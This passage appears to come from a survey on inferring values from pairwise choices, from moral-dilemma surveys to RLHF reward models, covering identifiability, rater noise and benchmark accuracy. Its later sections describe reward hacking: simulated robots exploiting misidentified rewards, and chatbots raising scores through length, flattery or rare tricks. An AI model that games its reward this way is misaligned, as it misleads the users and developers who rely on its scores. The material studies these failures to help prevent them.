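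The difference matters when the stakes go beyond those in the survey. A Moral Machine visitor might never let the car swerve, whoever is in its path. Each side has between one and five potential victims, so swerving can save a net of at most four lives. If each life has a weight of 1 and we ignore noise, a swerving penalty of 5 reproduces all this visitor's answers, and so does a penalty of 500. But if a real car has ten people in front of it and one in the other lane, swerving saves a net of nine lives, so the car swerves under a penalty of 5 but not under 500. The fitted utilities match the visitor's rule here only if the researcher happened to choose a penalty above nine.

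### When there may be no common scale

All of this assumes that Nora has some overall ranking to describe. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have a universal scale of value even for everyday choices. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The h-index measures how often other researchers cite a person's work. Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", standards that each make the candidates comparable for one purpose. They deny that there is a higher standard, such as "academic quality", on which 22 points of h-index could outweigh 3 points of teaching.

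Fitting a random utility model will produce an exchange rate anyway. Suppose a committee decides on research alone in 60% of its meetings and on teaching alone in the other 40%. It will choose the first candidate, who is the stronger researcher but the weaker teacher, 60% of the time, and a logit model will put that candidate's utility 0.41 above the other's. But if the first candidate's h-index rose to 100, the committee would still choose that candidate 60% of the time. A weighted sum with any positive weight on research would predict an increase.

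Walasek and Brown argue that without a common scale people have to rely on how options rank on each value, which leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose three patients rank in the order A, B, C on years to gain, in the order B, C, A on dependents, and in the order C, A, B on waiting time. Somebody who always picks the patient who ranks higher on more attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The best-fitting logit model gives all three patients the same utility and predicts an even split in every pair, as it would for someone who was indifferent between them, even though this person follows a fixed rule.

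They admit that it is hard to prove a negative, so they argue instead that many puzzling findings about choice become less surprising if people have no common scale of value. They also leave aside moral goods such as human dignity and body parts, so their argument does not directly cover kidneys. Still, it would be odd if people had a ready exchange rate between dependents and years on a waiting list but none between research and teaching.

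Psychologists who study constructed preferences also question whether choices come from stored utilities. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize still put a higher price on the second bet. If both answers came from the same utilities, they should have favoured the same bet. One explanation is that people often work out their preferences when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result.

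On this account, the survey helps to create the weights it is supposed to measure. The answers could still be very consistent, because a respondent who settles on an approach in the first few questions can apply it to the rest. A logit model would then fit well, but if the researcher had asked the same person to price the options instead, it might have fit well with different weights.

Some economists treat the inconsistencies these effects produce as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them. Correcting Nora's belief about cancer is a simple case, because there is a fact about how many years cancer takes from a person's life. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the general method assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell.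 The planner and reward argument showed that choices alone can't identify a person's true reward. If people construct their preferences as they answer, there may be no earlier reward to identify.

A hospital can still decide that one dependent counts as much as four years of waiting, and may have good reasons to. The weights would then be a policy that somebody has to defend, even if they were based on a survey of Nora's choices.

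### Classes of respondents as moral theories

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, give fitted weights a more ambitious role. They want AI systems to make decisions without assuming that any one moral theory is correct. The philosopher William MacAskill had proposed scoring each action by how choiceworthy it is under each theory, weighted by one's credence in the theory, which is how likely one thinks it is to be right:

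W(a) = Σ C(t)·Wₜ(a)

Here the sum runs over the theories t, C is the credence and Wₜ(a) is the score of action a under theory t. Martinho and colleagues replace the theories with latent classes, which are groups of respondents inferred from their choices, each with its own fitted weights. A class's utility for an action replaces Wₜ(a), and the share of people in the class replaces the credence.

Their data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each judged 16 transport schemes. A scheme could raise or lower vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. These are the weights on lowering each of them:

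| | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Financially-driven" (14%) | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "Want-it-all's" (65%) | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| "Efficient" (22%) | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Average, weighted by share | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| One model for everyone | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The last two rows follow from the published weights, shares and policy utilities. The classes clearly differ. To save every commuter 20 minutes a day, the "Efficient" class would accept about 24 more deaths a year, and the "Want-it-all's" about one. (The first figure is very uncertain, because the class's weight on deaths is barely distinguishable from zero.)

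It is much less clear that these are differences between moral theories. Vehicle tax is the only attribute with a statistically significant weight in the "Financially-driven" class, and members of that class would pay the tax themselves. This looks more like self-interest than a view about right and wrong. The weights in the "Want-it-all's" class would fit a utilitarian, but they would also fit someone who believes the state has a special duty to keep its roads safe. Martinho and colleagues treat each set of weights as a "multidimensional moral theory", but they decline to match any set with a named theory such as deontology.

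The number of theories also depends on a statistical judgment. Martinho and colleagues tried up to four classes, and BIC favoured four over three. They chose three because further classes would be hard to interpret and the fourth improved the fit less than the earlier ones had. Those are sensible reasons for summarising a survey with three classes, but they don't show that a society has only three moral theories.

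Each class's utility is a weighted sum, and an average of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the "morally uncertain" system makes exactly the same choices as one that is certain of the averages in the fourth row. Those averages are nearly proportional to the weights of the single model in the last row, which explains why the uncertain system and the single model disagreed on only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies. Both trade deaths against travel time at a single, fixed rate, so neither gives special protection to a class that strongly objects to a policy, although Martinho and colleagues take the 85 disagreements as a sign that moral uncertainty could matter.

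Averaging the classes also requires comparing their utilities, but the model sets the noise to 1 in every class. Although the "Financially-driven" class has 14% of the people, it contributes about 30% of the average weight on tax. Its members may care more about tax than other people do, or they may answer more predictably.

A tougher test would be to present the same respondents with a different kind of dilemma, such as a choice between kidney patients. If the classes reflect moral theories, a person's class should help predict those answers too, and people in the same class should give similar reasons. Martinho and colleagues used only the transport choices, so they could not check either prediction.

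Even if every class did hold a recognisable theory, the share of people in a class would not be a credence in that class's theory. The fact that 65% of people accept a theory doesn't make it 65% likely to be true, unless popularity is good evidence about morality.

### From what people choose to what a machine should do

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object to this kind of step in general. They say no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what is right. If few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. The fact that most people would spare the young likewise doesn't imply that a car ought to.

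They apply this to the Moral Machine model of Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. They find no fallacy in using it to summarize what a culture prefers, but they see a problem when a designer uses that summary to make a car behave morally. If a culture values the lives of an ethnic minority less, an accurate model will include that prejudice. The Moral Machine avoided this problem by leaving race and ethnicity out of its dilemmas, but that was an ethical decision that did not come from preference data, and it made the model a less accurate description of the culture.

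The word "utility" makes it easier to mistake a fitted utility for a value. Classical utilitarians say that people should maximise something good in itself, such as happiness. A fitted utility measures only what people prefer, which may reflect prejudice. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker note that the Moral Machine modellers said Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system "ensures global utility maximization". Noothigattu and colleagues had claimed only that it could make "credible decisions".

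A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have accepted slavery. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen whom to copy, and that choice already involved an ethical judgment.

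Defenders of preference surveys can retreat to the narrower premise that a public body should give some weight to what the public thinks when it has to settle a question on which reasonable people disagree. This premise is a moral claim, so the argument no longer derives an "ought" from an "is" alone. The example of slavery shows that the premise needs limits, like those that constitutions place on majorities, but not that public opinion should count for nothing. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's own proposal leaves some room for public opinion. They propose that ethical principles, including respect for autonomy, set conditions that an action must meet, and they expect that checking those conditions will often involve observing people's values and beliefs.

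The democratic premise offers only limited support, though. A vote has authority because everyone affected can take part, knows what they are deciding, and has had a chance to hear the arguments. The Moral Machine took answers from whoever visited its website, and those visitors judged single crashes rather than choosing a law. When Bigman and Gray asked how to program the cars, nearly everyone given the option of treating men and women equally chose it.

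Good fit can't make up for these gaps. A close referendum binds a government even if no model could have predicted the votes. But even if a model predicts nearly every click on a website, nobody is obliged to act on those predictions if the visitors were never asked to decide anything.

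## What follows for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

A hospital that surveys people about kidneys can examine the fitted weights before deciding how to use them, whereas developers train a chatbot directly on a reward model's scores. Both use the same logit model, so the same quantities are unidentified. Some of these gaps are harmless in training, but others do more damage than they would in a survey.

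### How a score becomes a target

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers first train a language model to imitate good replies that people have written. The developers then fit a reward model to people's comparisons and adjust the language model to raise the scores the reward model gives its replies.

The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt x and a reply y into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Freedman and colleagues' kidney model had three attributes, while LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096. Nobody chose LLaMA's attributes or knows what most of them mean, and training usually changes them along with the weights in the sum.

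For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic curve. If the preferred reply scores 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05. If it scores 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05.

In the last stage, developers treat the chatbot as a policy, π, which gives every possible reply a probability. They look for the policy with the highest value of

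average score − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the chatbot as it was before this stage. The number λ sets the price of moving. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Every reply's old probability gets multiplied by an exponential of its score, so a reply that the chatbot almost never wrote can become common if its score is high enough.

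A survey researcher uses fitted utilities to predict choices between options that somebody else supplies. Training a chatbot on a reward model instead uses the fitted utility to shape the options, by moving the chatbot towards replies with unusually high scores. These include replies that the reward model overrates, many of which are unlike anything the raters compared.

### A constant for every prompt

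Raters compare replies to one prompt at a time, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through an example with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy, reads a reward off the policy as λ·log(π/π_ref), and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. In the example, the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the "replies" are to keep the engine or replace it:

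| | Keep | Replace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, true reward | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Low mileage, recovered reward | 0.24 | −1.26 | 1.50 |
| High mileage, true reward | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.70 |
| High mileage, recovered reward | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.70 |

The gaps are exactly right, but the recovered reward for keeping a worn engine is slightly higher than the one for keeping a fresh engine, when the true reward is much lower.

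A constant added to the scores of all the replies to a prompt doesn't affect policy training, because the normalizing term Z(x) cancels it. It does matter if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to find the topics where a chatbot does badly, or to pass a conversation to a human whenever the score drops below 2. Comparisons within prompts can't justify such a threshold, though ratings against fixed anchors could.

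### Noise that varies by prompt

Some requests are so vague that raters can hardly tell what a good reply would be. Suppose raters pick the better of two replies 90% of the time when the request is clear. If their judgments are twice as noisy for a vague request, they pick a reply that is better by the same amount only 75% of the time. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.10, so a reward model that assumes constant noise estimates the difference in quality to be half as large for the vague request, although it is the same.

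Unlike the constants, this error changes the policy. With λ at 0.5 and two replies that start out equally likely, the trained chatbot would give the better reply 98.8% of the time for the clear request and 90% for the vague one. This difference might be reasonable if the raters wanted different things. If they were only in a hurry, training should have favored the better reply as strongly for the vague request as for the clear one.

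*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tries to separate the gap from the noise with stated preference strengths, which it treats as margins in units of reward. Say raters compare replies A, B and C to one prompt, and the model works with (gap − margin)/noise for each pair. Add this quantity for A against B to the one for B against C, and subtract the one for A against C. The unknown gaps cancel, leaving

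(margin of A over C − margin of A over B − margin of B over C) / noise

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/noise, so the noise is identified. If A's margin over C is 2 instead, this equals zero whatever the noise is, so the noise is not identified. A single pair of replies cannot identify the noise, and most prompts in the paper's training data have only one pair. The method therefore trains a network to predict the noise from the prompt and keeps the prediction between half and twice the typical level.

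One version of the method won 68% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO on 400 prompts and 65% on 800. That version also corrects for reply length, so these figures don't show how much the noise correction contributed. The judge was another reward model, and people might not agree with its choices.

### When the curve is wrong

The logistic curve may be wrong. Suppose the layout of the comparison page makes half the raters lean towards the first reply by 1.5 units and the other half lean towards the second by as much. Suppose also that raters are otherwise consistent, with each group following a logistic curve four times as steep as usual. A true gap of 1 between the replies then produces a 56% preference for the better one, and a true gap of 2 produces 94%. Fitting a standard logit model to these percentages would give gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap would look more than eleven times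 as large as the first when it is only twice as large.

Kallus removes the assumption by not estimating rewards at all. If a policy is the best one for the true reward, then log(π/π_ref) equals that reward up to a unit and a constant for each prompt. Every candidate policy therefore implies a gap for each pair of replies. For the right policy, the share of people who prefer the first reply depends only on this gap, through some rising curve. DPO takes the curve to be logistic, while Kallus estimates it or avoids it in one of three ways:

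- For each candidate policy, find the rising curve that fits the comparisons best, then adjust the policy and repeat.
- Estimate the curve by regressing people's answers on the implied gaps, in a way that makes small errors in the curve matter little.
- Pick the policy whose implied gaps give the highest AUC, which needs no curve.

The unit of the reward stays unknown, but Kallus sets a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from π_ref instead of penalizing that movement with a fixed weight λ. Doubling every reward would change the best policy for a given λ but not for a given limit. This choice of goal makes the unit irrelevant, which more comparisons could not have done.

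The method requires that the best policy be among those the network can represent, that the replies vary enough for the gaps to constrain each other, and that one curve hold for every prompt. The last condition rules out noise that varies by prompt, so the method doesn't solve the previous problem.

Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons with curves like the one in the layout example. When the true curve was logistic, all the methods did well. As the curve became less logistic, DPO got worse, and the regression method did best throughout. A small test with the language model Qwen3 showed a similar pattern, except that the ranking method was the most stable of the three. The preferences in that test came from another reward model rather than human raters, so the result is evidence only of robustness to a wrong curve.

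### Accuracy and length

Liu and colleagues illustrate human feedback with a real comparison in which someone asked two chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but it was more accurate, longer and more cautious, so the comparison can't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

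Suppose every training pair is like this. One reply is accurate and 200 words long, and the other is inaccurate and 100 words long. Raters care only about accuracy and choose the accurate reply 95% of the time, which is a gap of about 3. A score can give 3 points for accuracy, 3 points for every 100 words, or 1.5 points for each, and fit the comparisons equally well:

| Reply | Accuracy only | Length only | Half and half |
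|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 200 words | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Inaccurate, 100 words | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accurate, 100 words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inaccurate, 1,000 words | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The first two rows are the training pair, and their scores differ by 3 in every column. All three scores would have the same 95% accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. Nora's survey had the same problem when every young patient had children, but optimization makes it worse. Under the half-and-half score, a false reply of 1,000 words beats a true one of 200 by more than 10 points. Being true adds at most 1.5 points, while the points for length have no upper limit, so training can always raise the score by adding words.

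Ordinary training would find the half-and-half score in this example. Both weights start at zero, and every comparison changes them by the same amount because the two attributes always differ together.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this failure in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. They generated 52,326 comparisons between robot movements for each of three tasks and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

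| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. A robot trained on these rewards moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

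Poor training of the robots can't explain this, because the learned reward scored their bad behaviour higher than that of the successful robots (277 against 124 for feeding). Removing attributes that had nothing to do with the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot. Across the experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons was not strongly related to performance, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

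*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in chatbots, where reward models often favour longer replies even when these are no more helpful. It proposes adding ties, chosen for how much they reduce the model's reliance on the wrong attribute. In the example above, one tie between two accurate replies of different lengths would be enough in principle, because only a weight of zero on length predicts an even split.

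That works for an attribute someone has thought of. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated misleading attributes, so correcting one shifts optimization to the others. A chatbot that can no longer increase its reward by writing more might do so by agreeing with the user. Corrections can also remove something people wanted. The paper cites 2025 experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer reply.

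### Which ambiguities are harmless

Quantities that the data cannot determine matter only if they change the result someone needs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same outcome in that use.

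They study decisions that unfold over many steps, such as a robot's movements. Comparisons of complete sequences can't distinguish a reward R from

R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function with the same value at every starting point. Over a whole sequence, each Φ cancels against the next one, so every sequence gains or loses the same constant. The best policy stays the same. Chatbot raters never compare replies to different prompts, so in their case the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, with the same harmless result.

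Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. Someone who makes no errors would rank them the same way in both cases. But suppose a robot must choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 5 on average. It should take the coin toss if the middle outcome is worth 1 and the certain outcome if it is worth 9. Comparisons with logistic noise distinguish the two cases.

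For most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues consider, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy in the same environment. The result assumes unlimited data, a correct model of the noise and an environment that doesn't change. If the environment changes, a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can fail badly. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal chance. Rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y fit the expert's behaviour as well as 0 for X and 10 for Y, because the action is worth 5 on average either way. If X becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 9 under the first pair of rewards and 1 under the second.

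Tien and colleagues' robot results don't contradict the theorem. Unlimited data in Skalse and colleagues' sense includes many comparisons of every possible pair of movements, including movements behind the person's head. The robots' training data contained hardly any movements behind the head.

### Small errors that training can find

With real data, what matters is how much the policy concentrates on replies that were rare in training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that depends on two quantities, the reward model's error on its own training distribution and a coefficient C that grows as the policy moves away from it. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows why. If C is the training-data average of the squared ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, then

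average error under the policy ≤ √C × root-mean-square error in training

Suppose ordinary replies are worth 0 and get a score of 0. One reply in 10,000 uses a trick that is worth −2 but scores 3. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05, and about one held-out comparison in 5,000 would involve such a reply. The formula for the best policy then gives:

| Price of moving (λ) | Share of replies with the trick | Average score | True average |
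|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 2.83 | −1.88 |

In the last row, C is about 8,900, so the bound allows an average error of 94 × 0.05, or 4.7, and the actual error is just as large. Low training error therefore guarantees a good policy only if that error is small compared with 1/√C for every policy that training might reach. If the policy can write replies that never occur in the training distribution, there is no bound. A penalty can also stop working suddenly, as the table shows, where halving λ turned a rare fault into the normal reply.

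Collecting more comparisons between the same kinds of replies doesn't always help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which replies it was fitted to. Suppose people prefer longer replies up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. A reward model that is linear in length and fitted to replies of 100 to 200 words scores longer replies higher, however many comparisons there are, and this becomes wrong once the chatbot's replies exceed 300 words.

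### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of held-out comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whether its own scores predict the quality of the trained chatbot. A low score was a rough sign that the chatbot would do poorly. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. On a shared set of tasks, these chatbots rose from a starting point of 54.1 to close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. Results were significantly worse when the reward model had a different base model from the chatbot or was trained on different prompts.

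*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models of a newer kind, which write out a judgment before giving a verdict. The two models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the study used each to train a copy of the same chatbot. Reward scores rose steadily in both runs, but while one chatbot kept improving, the other's performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

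In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 13 reward models and four language models. They measured both accuracy and real improvement against another reward model, which they used as the standard of true quality. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Accuracy does not depend on the scale of the scores, which is one reason for the weak link. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly with gaps of only 0.01 would have perfect accuracy, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the scores of the chatbot's own replies hardly vary. The same reward model can give varied scores to one chatbot's replies and nearly constant scores to another's, so a benchmark that evaluates reward models alone cannot show which is best.

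Shang and colleagues add that some reward-model errors help training. Training by small steps raises a reply's log-odds in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reply. In their example, the best reply is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and many bad ones −1. If the chatbot writes the mediocre reply 20% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, the mediocre reply initially gains about 175 times as fast, and training can stall there. Training with a reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre reply at −1 would reach the best one sooner. They proved this for a simplified policy with one prompt. A revised accuracy measure that doesn't penalize probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

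Which judge looks better can also depend on how long training lasts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a chatbot trained with a specially trained judge that reasons before answering peaked at a quality rating of 803, ahead of one trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size. By the end of training, the first chatbot had fallen to 501 and the second had reached 542.

Better tests may narrow this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track the quality of the resulting chatbot much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Accuracy has some use, since very inaccurate reward models produced worse chatbots in *RewardBench 2*. But these studies show that held-out accuracy, which reveals little about values, also only weakly predicts what happens when a developer optimizes the score.

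### A reward model only has to improve behaviour

A developer can reply that a reward model doesn't need to recover the true reward as long as it makes the chatbot better. There is good evidence for this. Chatbots trained with *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) outperformed the official versions that the base models' developers had released. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models with quite different accuracies all improved the starting chatbot.

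*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shows that correcting a flawed reward in only a few situations can be enough to restore good behaviour. The method starts with a reward that a person wrote, such as average speed as a measure of good traffic flow, which could lead cars to block the on-ramps. It trains a policy on that reward, collects comparisons between the policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour people reject. In simulations, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, so real raters might be harder to learn from.

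The method works because raters judge replies that the optimized policy actually produces. In the example of accuracy and length, raters who saw the false 1,000-word reply would reject it, and the next reward model would have to give it a lower score. The practical defence is strongest when developers keep collecting comparisons on the chatbot's new replies and stop training once an independent measure of quality stops rising.

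The independent measure must not share the reward model's mistakes. Several of these experiments used a second reward model or a language model as the judge. If the judge and the original reward model both learned from raters who reward flattery, both will give a more flattering chatbot a higher score. Developers can often check computer code or arithmetic without relying on comparisons, but for advice on a moral dilemma they may have only more comparisons, which show little more than what similar raters prefer.

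### Why preference optimization is not welfare analysis

Economists use fitted utilities, often converted into money, to estimate how much a policy benefits people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that optimizing a chatbot for preferences is not this kind of analysis unless the learned reward has an interpretation beyond fitting the comparisons. The reward scores also have an arbitrary zero point and unit, and the data support them only for the kinds of replies that people compared.

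Suppose an update raises a chatbot's average score by 1 on medical questions and lowers it by 0.5 on coding questions. To conclude that users are better off overall, a developer would need to know that a point represents the same difference in quality on both. But if the medical raters were more consistent, a point on medical questions represents a smaller difference. The points can't be converted into money either, because money isn't one of the 4,096 attributes.

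The score also depends on who the raters are and how the fit combines their preferences. In the simplest case, it ranks options by their Borda count. The survey describes a 2024 theorem about reward models that are a weighted sum of fixed attributes. Under the usual loss, such a model can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the second, so a higher score may not mean that anyone is better off.

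Language models increasingly do the rating in place of people. In constitutional AI, a language model compares replies according to a short list of written principles, and other developers ask an existing language model which reply is better. As the survey notes, the preferences in the data then no longer come from a sample of any human population. Even if a reward model fit these comparisons perfectly, its scores would describe another model's judgments and the developers' written principles.
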